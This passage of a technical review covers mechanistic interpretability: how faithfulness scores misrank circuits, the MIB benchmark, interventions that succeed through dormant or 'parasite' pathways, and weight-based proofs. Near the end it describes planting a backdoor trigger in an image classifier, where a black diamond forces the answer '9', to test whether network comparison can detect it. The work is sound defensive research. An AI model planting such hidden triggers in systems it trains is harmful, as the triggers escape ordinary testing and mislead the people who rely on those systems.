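Faithfulness scores catch failures that overlap misses, but they also have problems. Geng and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than. For each task, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns which connections to keep) 30 times each to find circuits. All the circuits for a task had the same number of components or connections, because a larger circuit would naturally preserve more behaviour.

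Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score used KL divergence to compare the circuit's probabilities with the model's on 100 prompts. The agreement score measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 different prompts. For Greater-Than, any valid later year counted. Of two circuits, the team called the one with higher agreement better. A misranking occurred when the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score.

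With resampling ablation, misranking rates on the four published tasks were 13.2% for pairs of Edge-SP circuits, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. On the InterpBench networks, they ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. The rates also depended on what the faithfulness test put in place of the missing activations. These are the combined results for the four published tasks:

| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Pairs misranked | Median loss of agreement | Losses of at least 5 points |
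|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 0.67 points | 36 of 959 |
| Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 point | 136 of 1,467 |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 points | 506 of 2,192 |

Most of the losses are small. The team tested each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a difference of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Differences that small would sometimes reverse by chance, since the two scores come from different prompts. The larger losses are less likely to be due to chance, and they are much more common with zero ablation.

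Some disagreement is also inevitable because the scores measure different things. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but gets the answer wrong. Another circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 gets the answer right, even though its divergence is 0.47. It isn't obvious which circuit is the better explanation.

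Agreement on answers is also a fidelity measure, so the study mainly shows that two fidelity measures disagree. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without having the same mechanism. They also always used resampling to measure agreement, which probably favours faithfulness scores that use resampling.

There is some indirect evidence that a circuit agrees with its network more often when it captures the network's actual mechanism. The known circuits in the ten InterpBench networks agreed with their networks on 97% to 100% of answers. Replacing 75% of the connections in one of these circuits with others lowered average agreement from 99.9% to 3.1%. But in another network, the same change lowered it only from 97.3% to 90.2%, so agreement stayed high even with most of the true circuit gone. The published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed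 with its model only 34% of the time, and several search methods found circuits with higher average agreement. Either the published circuit is incomplete or agreement is a poor test of it.

### How ablation changes the circuit's surroundings

The edited circuits provide stronger evidence than the ones found by search, because the team knew which components it had replaced. In one InterpBench network, the team compared the true circuit, which agreed with the network on 99.9% of answers, with 180 edited versions of the same size. With zero ablation, the circuit with lower agreement had the higher faithfulness score in 129 of the 180 comparisons. Its agreement was 61 percentage points lower on average, so the higher score usually went to an edited circuit that reproduced the network's answers poorly. The lower-agreement circuit scored higher in two comparisons with resampling and in none with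 mean ablation.

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to context distortion, which occurs when ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Zero ablation can remove a constant that the circuit needs, as in the earlier example of a component that subtracts 10 from its input. A researcher might reasonably leave the source of the constant out of the circuit, since the constant carries no information about the sentence. A worse circuit that doesn't rely on the constant could then get a higher score. InterpBench networks may be especially prone to this problem because their training allows constant signals from outside the circuit.

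Mean ablation can be more misleading than zero ablation. In the team's comparison of the published IOI circuit with edited versions, mean ablation misranked 34% of the pairs and zero ablation only 4%. Resampled activations can also mislead, because an activation that is normal for one prompt may conflict with what the circuit is computing on another.

To test this account, the team selected 100 misranked pairs in which the worse circuit's agreement was at least half a point lower. They restored the intact model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated faithfulness. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, covering 5% to 80% of the places where such activations could enter. A selection succeeded only if it corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and a separate set.

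This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and it typically restored the activations entering a single component. The circuits stayed the same, so the activations around them affected which one scored higher.

The success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the team had up to 50 attempts per pair and ran no matched controls. Similar changes might also turn correct rankings into wrong ones. Restored activations may supply information that the circuit should have computed, so Geng and colleagues present restoration as a way to diagnose errors rather than as a better score. If a circuit works only when one outside component behaves normally, it may be best to add that component to the explanation.

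### A benchmark with separate tracks

Different studies use different tasks and scores, so it is hard to tell whether search methods are improving. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, the prompts and the prompt used for each swap. Its main tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and its language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It has two tracks, one for scoring circuits and one for scoring attempts to locate a particular variable.

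The circuit track tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and calculates the normalised faithfulness score f for each. It then summarises the results in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as circuit size goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1. Lower is better.

Suppose one method's circuits have f = 1 at every size, so its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. Another method's circuits have f = 1.4 up to half the size of the network and f = 1 above that, so its CPR is 1.2 and its CMD is 0.2. The second method has the higher CPR because its smaller circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Someone who wants to explain the model should prefer the first method, which has the lower CMD.

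Large circuits carry most of the weight in both areas. Circuits with up to 2% of the connections, the size that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for, cover only 2% of the range. A method could therefore score well without finding circuits small enough to study.

For one InterpBench network that performs IOI, the benchmark also measures structure directly. It calculates the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it. This is an overlap measure that doesn't require a cutoff. Some of the results for IOI were:

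| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Ranking of true connections in the InterpBench network (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Testing each connection directly gave the best fidelity on GPT-2 small, but in a different network with a known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. EAP with mean ablation had much lower fidelity on GPT-2 small but was among the best at finding the known circuit. Because the results come from different networks, they don't strictly contradict each other. The direct test is also slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It considers each connection alone, which may not predict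 the effect of removing many together. Still, choosing a method by its fidelity on GPT-2 small would have meant picking the worst one for recovering the known circuit.

The version of EAP-IG that blends prompts did best on average across all the language models and tasks. Circuits made of whole components did poorly, partly because including a component means including all its outgoing connections.

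The track for causal variables uses IIA on most tasks. A researcher submits a location in the model and a way of dividing the activations there into features, then says which features hold the variable. In the addition task, the variable is the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the chosen features hold the carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

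None of the methods convincingly located the carry. Gemma 2 2B stayed at chance, and the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B had an IIA of 65%. The models may not carry at all, or they may represent the carry in a way that these methods can't detect. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows how the models add.

The methods found other variables more easily. For multiple-choice science questions, one hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. In Gemma 2 2B, distributed alignment search (DAS) located the position with an average IIA of 76% across layers, compared with 63% for selecting individual neurons and 54% for selecting features from a sparse autoencoder. DAS did best in most of the comparisons, and autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. Part of DAS's advantage comes from its training,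 which maximises the same kind of score that the track uses, whereas the autoencoders were trained without information about the variable. The track leaves out questions that the model gets wrong, so these results don't explain its mistakes.

Later entries improved the scores on both tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team combined the scores of several search methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for the best earlier method. On average, these circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the whole model does, so they describe its normal behaviour poorly. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples, and achieved some of the lowest CMD scores. None of the competition's circuit entries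 has a score on the network with the known circuit, so all the reported progress is in fidelity.

Arad and colleagues report that a team using non-linear maps made large gains on the variable track. Sutter and colleagues could make such maps fit the wrong algorithm, so a higher score on this track may not mean a better explanation.

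## Interventions that work through pathways the network does not normally use

A swap can give the predicted output by setting off a calculation that the network never performs on ordinary inputs. A successful swap therefore does not show that the network normally uses the swapped activations in the same way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is especially prone to this problem because it searches for whatever direction makes the swaps succeed.

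### A direction made from two irrelevant ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The neuron h₃ carries x to the output. The neuron h₁ also holds x, but it is disconnected, since nothing reads it. The neuron h₂ is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0.

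Suppose the experimenter takes activations from a run with x = 5 and inserts them into a run with x = 1. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone does nothing. But DAS can also rotate the activations and swap a mixture, such as h₁ + h₂, while leaving h₁ − h₂ as it was. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2:

| What the experimenter swaps | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
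| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Swapping the mixture of h₁ and h₂ has the same effect on the output as swapping h₃. Of these two neurons, only h₁ differs between the runs, and the output does not depend on it. But the rotation turns part of that difference into a change in h₂, which does affect the output.

Feed-forward layers in language models have many directions that could form such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected. Suppose an earlier component sends some information to a later one through the residual stream, the running total that all layers read and add to. A feed-forward layer between them also receives the information, so its activations will probably vary with it along some disconnected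 direction, even if the layer makes no use of it. Another direction in the same layer could pass the information on if something activated it.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the name-completion task, which requires GPT-2 small to track which of two names came first. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward layer they chose contributes little to the task. DAS nevertheless found a direction there that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Without the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%, and swapping the entire layer's activations slightly increased the preference. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads.

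They also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding an effective direction in the original layer is not evidence that it has learned about them.

### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree that such directions will be common in feed-forward layers but object to calling them illusions. Natural activations often vary along disconnected directions, so an accurate description of those activations may include a disconnected part.

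They argue that removing this part can make a good direction look bad, and give h₃ in the copying network as an example. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction is partly disconnected too. After removing that part, they calculate that the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as a normal swap along a direction would. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The mixture h₁ + h₂ also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. The example is too small, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction.

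Another of their arguments is harder to dismiss. The network's output can also be written as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

Under this description, the mixture does carry x to the output, and another direction always cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network, but they doubt that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components has learned a pair of strong signals that cancel exactly. Their result with random weights supports this doubt, since such pairs evidently appear without learning.

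Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from language models weak. Swapping along the feed-forward direction changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as DAS finding nothing. A large percentage fall in preference may not matter much, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often share a signal, so three components with this much influence could together change the answer.

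In a further experiment, changing the activations along a trained direction made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. But each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the result may show only that some change to the activations produces the desired answer.

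### Swaps that produce unnatural activations

Dormant pathways are one instance of a broader problem that Grant, Han and colleagues call divergence in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). An intervention is divergent if it produces activations outside the range the network reaches by itself.

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. If an experimenter takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. Rotating the coordinates doesn't help, because the circle stays the same. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps are guaranteed to stay within the natural activations only if every combination of the individual coordinates' values occurs naturally. For a region without gaps or dents, this means a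 box whose sides line up with the coordinates. With any other shape, enough swaps will produce an unnatural activation.

The team checked three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than a comparable natural sample was. Divergence therefore isn't limited to one method, but these results don't show how often it leads to wrong conclusions.

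Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what the rest of the network computes. For example, if later layers use only the sign of an activation, an unusually large positive value doesn't change the answer. Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out in a layer's output doesn't affect claims about that output, but it can mislead someone studying the individual weights.

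The team's example of harmful divergence has four activations, h₁ to h₄, and three neurons:

- n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any of the neurons is active, and B otherwise. Only four inputs occur naturally. The experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the two groups, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

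| Input | h₁ to h₄ | n₁ to n₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, after the addition | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, after the addition | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both interventions succeed, so a success rate of 100% would not show how they differ. On the first B input, only n₃ is active, and n₃ is never active on a natural input. On the second, the answer comes from n₁, which the network uses to recognise A.

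### Planted pathways as a test for detectors

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) evaluated methods for detecting interventions that succeed for the wrong reason. They planted extra pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway activates only when a particular combination of activations exceeds the highest value that combination reaches on any of the benchmark's prompts, so the pathways are inactive in ordinary runs and don't affect the models' answers. To find out whether a successful intervention depended on the planted pathways, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer flipped.

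The experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject and choosing "he" or "she" to match a person. Some of the pathways used new neurons or pushed existing neurons outside their normal range. Others were spread over 128 existing neurons that each stayed within their normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

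Liu and Chen proposed detecting harmful interventions by looking at the later layers, rather than by measuring how far the changed activations are from natural ones. Their detector reruns the intervention while limiting each later neuron to the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrinks a lot, the preference depended on activity outside those ranges. A more elaborate version first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones, which can also expose unusual combinations of activations.

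The scores below give the probability that a detector rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Chance is 0.5, and each range covers the averages for the different models and tasks:

| Detector | Pathways visible in individual neurons | Pathways visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
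| Limiting later neurons to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural ones, then limiting them | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often need bigger changes. The good results in the middle column are less impressive than they look. A new neuron is normally zero, so limiting it to its normal range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that defined the correct label. On the harder pathways, no detector worked reliably for every model and task.

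DAS often used the planted pathways when it could. On the "he" or "she" task, when the pathways were visible in individual neurons, they supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, the share of such successes ranged from under 1% to 76%, with the lowest in GPT-2.

These figures don't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the main directions in which activations vary. When they excluded one main direction in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes on the verb task relied on such neurons. None of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B did. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted combinations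 of normal-looking neurons, so the low rates are very weak evidence about how common pathways of that kind are.

### Parasite features

A misleading pathway can also be active. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two directions that a network uses for unrelated purposes. One separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. Together they look like a single variable, which the team calls a parasite feature.

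To test this, they invented a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is", but "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are".

A map can make a model appear to follow the rule, as in this example with invented numbers. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let the model choose a plural verb whenever another activation, s, is above 0. Both sentences have singular subjects, so s = −1 and the model chooses "is" in both. The map describes these activations by two new coordinates, g and s − g, which are −1 and 0 for the man and 1 and −2 for the woman. If the experimenter changes the man's first coordinate to the woman's value, 1, and keeps the second at 0, then s becomes 1 and the model chooses "are". Changing the woman's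 first coordinate to the man's value gives s = −3, and the verb stays singular, as the rule predicts.

A rotation has less freedom, because it has to read and write along the same direction. Here it could raise s by at most 1, to exactly 0, which isn't enough. If s had started at −0.9, a rotation would have worked too.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. There must be a direction that separates the two groups and a different direction that controls the output. If the two are perpendicular, the map multiplies differences along the separating direction by some number k and adds them to the steering direction. Swaps between groups must move every activation far enough to change the output, while swaps within a group must not move any across the boundary. A suitable k exists if

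gap ÷ spread > distance ÷ separation

The gap is the smallest distance from any natural activation to the steering boundary, and the spread is the largest difference within a group. The distance is the furthest a swap might have to move an activation, and the separation is the smallest difference between the groups.

The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to match the proposed algorithm, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. The team leaves this condition implicit. The invented agreement rule violates it, since the model normally chooses a singular verb for both men and women. Many verbs can continue each sentence, so in this task the team measured how much each swap raised the odds of the intended verb form. In the language model Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates shifted the odds strongly on held-out sentences, and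 did so more consistently than a rotation alone.

They then plotted the model's response at many points in those two coordinates. The direction that separated the subjects by gender was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. When they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up.

The team's other main example is the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Rotations had failed to locate it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Changing the supposed carry should change the answer by 10. But the team could train the map to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead, with at least 96.6% accuracy, even though no sensible account of addition has a carry worth, for example, 7.

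They also ablated the two coordinates, which lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy after ablating random pairs averaged 99.12%. So the model's accuracy barely depends on the two coordinates, although other components might have compensated for their loss. The model may still compute a carry elsewhere or in another form.

### Which extra checks help

Testing on held-out inputs takes little effort and would expose a direction that works only for one pair of facts, but it doesn't rule out a wrong mechanism. The feed-forward direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 also worked on sentences with new names, objects and templates. Sutter and colleagues trained a map that used a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama judged its sentiment positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data, swaps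 still made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

Keeping activations close to natural ones helps more, but it requires examples with the intended values. Grant and colleagues penalised activations after a swap for differing from the average of natural activations with those values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The dataset contained few examples with the intended values, so they had to generate more. An average of natural activations can also be unnatural. In the three-neuron example, the average of the two A inputs activates no neurons, so the network would answer B.

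Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2, on the "he" or "she" task with visible pathways, this lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. The share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, which seems well worth the lower success rate. But when they also prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways. The penalty may be less effective against parasite features, because a swap can move activations to a state that the network naturally reaches on other inputs.

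Researchers can also give random values to the parts that an explanation leaves out, as Causal Abstraction Error does. In the copying network, this would immediately show that h₂ can affect the output, but it would also count against the correct explanation, that h₃ carries x. Limiting neurons to their normal range avoids this problem, but this requires extra runs and a record of the normal range for each answer.

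Another useful check for a learned map is to train the same kind of map on a rule that the network clearly doesn't follow, like the carry worth 7. This takes about as much computation as training the original map. If the nonsense rule passes, a high score for the sensible rule is weak evidence that the network follows it.

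## Checks made from the weights: proofs and algebraic comparison

Someone could train an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appears in the corner of a picture. If no test picture contains the diamond, testing won't reveal the trigger, whether researchers compare outputs or swap activations. Sampling can only find errors that have some chance of appearing in the sample, and rare ones can take thousands of tests to find. But the weights are the same for every input, so a calculation from the weights can sometimes establish something about all inputs, including those nobody has tried.

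### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a way to check an explanation by turning it into a program. The program reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound, a number that the network's accuracy can't fall below. A general proof guarantees that this bound holds for any network, even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation tends to produce a bound too low to be useful, such as 0%.

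The main case is a small transformer that outputs the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one attention head and no feed-forward layers. According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

There are about 16.8 million possible lists. A brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without needing an explanation of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

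A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. In the list (10, 20, 50, 30), the 10 and the 20 might push the network towards a wrong answer, but together they can't do more harm than two copies of the worse one. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on every list made from 50, a final 30 and copies of one other number in the list, it is also right on the original list. The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 of these, each with a few variants. According to the explanation, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter much, so the program assumes the worst order.

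A still shorter proof doesn't try every value of the third number. A number 5 below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention, so the program can assume it does the most damage such a number could. This assumption usually weakens the proven result only slightly.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| All combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
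| Worst case for the third number | 2 million | 70.2% |

Wherever the program doesn't calculate something exactly, it uses the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation. A proof replaces the unexplained parts with the worst possible values, whereas an ordinary ablation test might use an average or a value from another input.

This can be too pessimistic when the program treats parts separately. Suppose one part adds 10y to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The two always cancel. But a program that looks for the worst case in each part uses y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, and calculates that the score could drop by 10. The program can avoid this by moving the second part's average effect for each y into the first part before looking for worst cases. Without this step, the last proof in the table guarantees only 34.9%.

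### Length, tightness and faithfulness

Either a tight bound or a short proof is easy to get on its own, since brute force gives the exact accuracy and an empty proof gives a bound of 0%. A good explanation should allow a proof that is short and gives a tight bound. Across 102 kinds of proof and 151 trained networks, Gross and colleagues found a clear trade-off, with shorter proofs giving looser bounds. The shorter proofs also relied on more of the explanation, so they left fewer free parameters to fill in by observation. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion, while the proof that checks combinations of three numbers leaves about 16,000.

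They also compared proofs of equal length. Some of these proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention regardless of the last number. This pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varied between networks. The bounds were tighter where the pattern was more dominant, and the explanation therefore more faithful. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, a network with a ratio of 800 had a bound about 8 percentage points higher than one with a ratio of 400, measured as a share of its true accuracy. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Some relationship like this is expected, because the program uses the worst case for whatever the pattern leaves out.

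These leftovers are also the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Suppose that 1,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total will typically be about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10. The problem is worse when one part of a network feeds into another. In the small transformer, simplifying each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but that makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

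Longer inputs are much less of a problem. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof based on three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Using proofs to choose between explanations

The two teams mentioned at the start of this reference, who gave contradictory explanations of the same model, studied networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. One team described the networks as multiplying matrices that represent the permutations, while the other described neurons that treat whole families of permutations alike. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to investigate the disagreement and found additional structure that accounts for both observations.

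To test an explanation, their program builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each pair of permutations, it calculates the margin between the right answer's score and the highest score of any other answer in the idealised network. It then calculates an upper limit on how much smaller this margin could be in the real network. If the margin is 5 and can shrink by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. The new explanation implies a symmetry that makes the margin the same for every pair, so the program has to run the idealised network only once.

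They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The explanation based on families of permutations gave a bound of 0% for every network. The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. The team inspected these and found that many differed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons it requires.

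Interventions had been less informative. The second team had supported its explanation with several interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same ones on a network for which that explanation can't be true. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound only weak evidence against one, because someone may have turned a good explanation into a clumsy proof.

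The networks in these two studies had one layer of attention or one hidden layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a transformer that has a feed-forward layer but pays fixed, equal attention to its inputs. The transformer adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out, but could check the connection only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

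∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the approximation error depends on how the rectangles are spaced. The team could therefore use the weights to bound the error in time proportional to the number of parameters.

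Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compact proofs can evaluate any causal explanation of a network, regardless of how researchers found it. They also say that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

Other proofs cover all small changes to a given input rather than every possible input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for circuits by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then using verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. On four image datasets, circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs remained faithful to the network under all these changes only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time. The circuits found with proofs always did, by construction, and were only slightly larger. But finding one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second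 for sampling.

A second guarantee keeps the input fixed and allows the replacement activations outside the circuit to take any value in a continuous range. Circuits chosen with zero or mean ablation passed this stricter test 33% to 63% of the time. The software can also certify both guarantees together. The experiments used small image classifiers, and the input regions they covered would probably not include a picture with a black diamond pasted onto it.

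Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar software to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models, mainly GPT-2. For each layer, they collect the activations produced by a sentence and variants of it with synonyms, then define a region containing them. The verifier computes an upper bound on the error of any single output of the replacement anywhere in that region. A separate search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the largest error. Both bounds rise in later layers, so the increase isn't only due to the verifier being too cautious.

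Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of its objective lowered the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. This low number may accurately reflect GPT-2, which changes its prediction for 21% of sentences after a single synonym replacement. The guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Connecting them into a proof about the whole model would require every output from one layer's region to fall inside the next layer's region, and the regions are still too small for that.

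### Comparing networks built from multiplications

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid regions and worst cases by using networks without ReLU. Each hidden unit multiplies together two weighted sums of its inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Every output is therefore a polynomial, and researchers can compare two polynomials by their coefficients.

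Two networks can have different weights even when they compute the same polynomial. Suppose one network has a single hidden unit that multiplies a first sum, x₁, by a second, x₂, and another network has the two sums swapped. Both compute x₁x₂. But in a table with an entry for every ordered pair of inputs, the first network has a 1 at (x₁, x₂) and the second has a 1 at (x₂, x₁), so the tables have no nonzero entries in common. If each 1 is split equally between the two positions, both tables have ½ in each position and are identical.

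Tensor similarity makes this correction and then compares the tables:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A | M | B⟩ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A and B are the two tables, known as tensors. M removes differences that come only from the order of the inputs. The denominator, also calculated with M, keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the networks compute the same function, except that one may be a positive multiple of the other.

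With the recommended version of M, the numerator equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. For the outputs x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₁², for example, the average product is 1 and the average squares are 1 and 4, so the similarity is 1 / (√1 × √4) = 0.5. These averages can be calculated from the coefficients without any data. Jacobian matching, by contrast, compares two models at one input at a time.

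The team tested this on the black diamond. They trained a network to read house numbers from photographs, then continued training with the diamond added to 10% of the images and those images labelled "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. For each measure, they calculated how much more similar the saved copies of the network were within each stage of training than between the two stages:

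| What the measure compares | Difference between the stages |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
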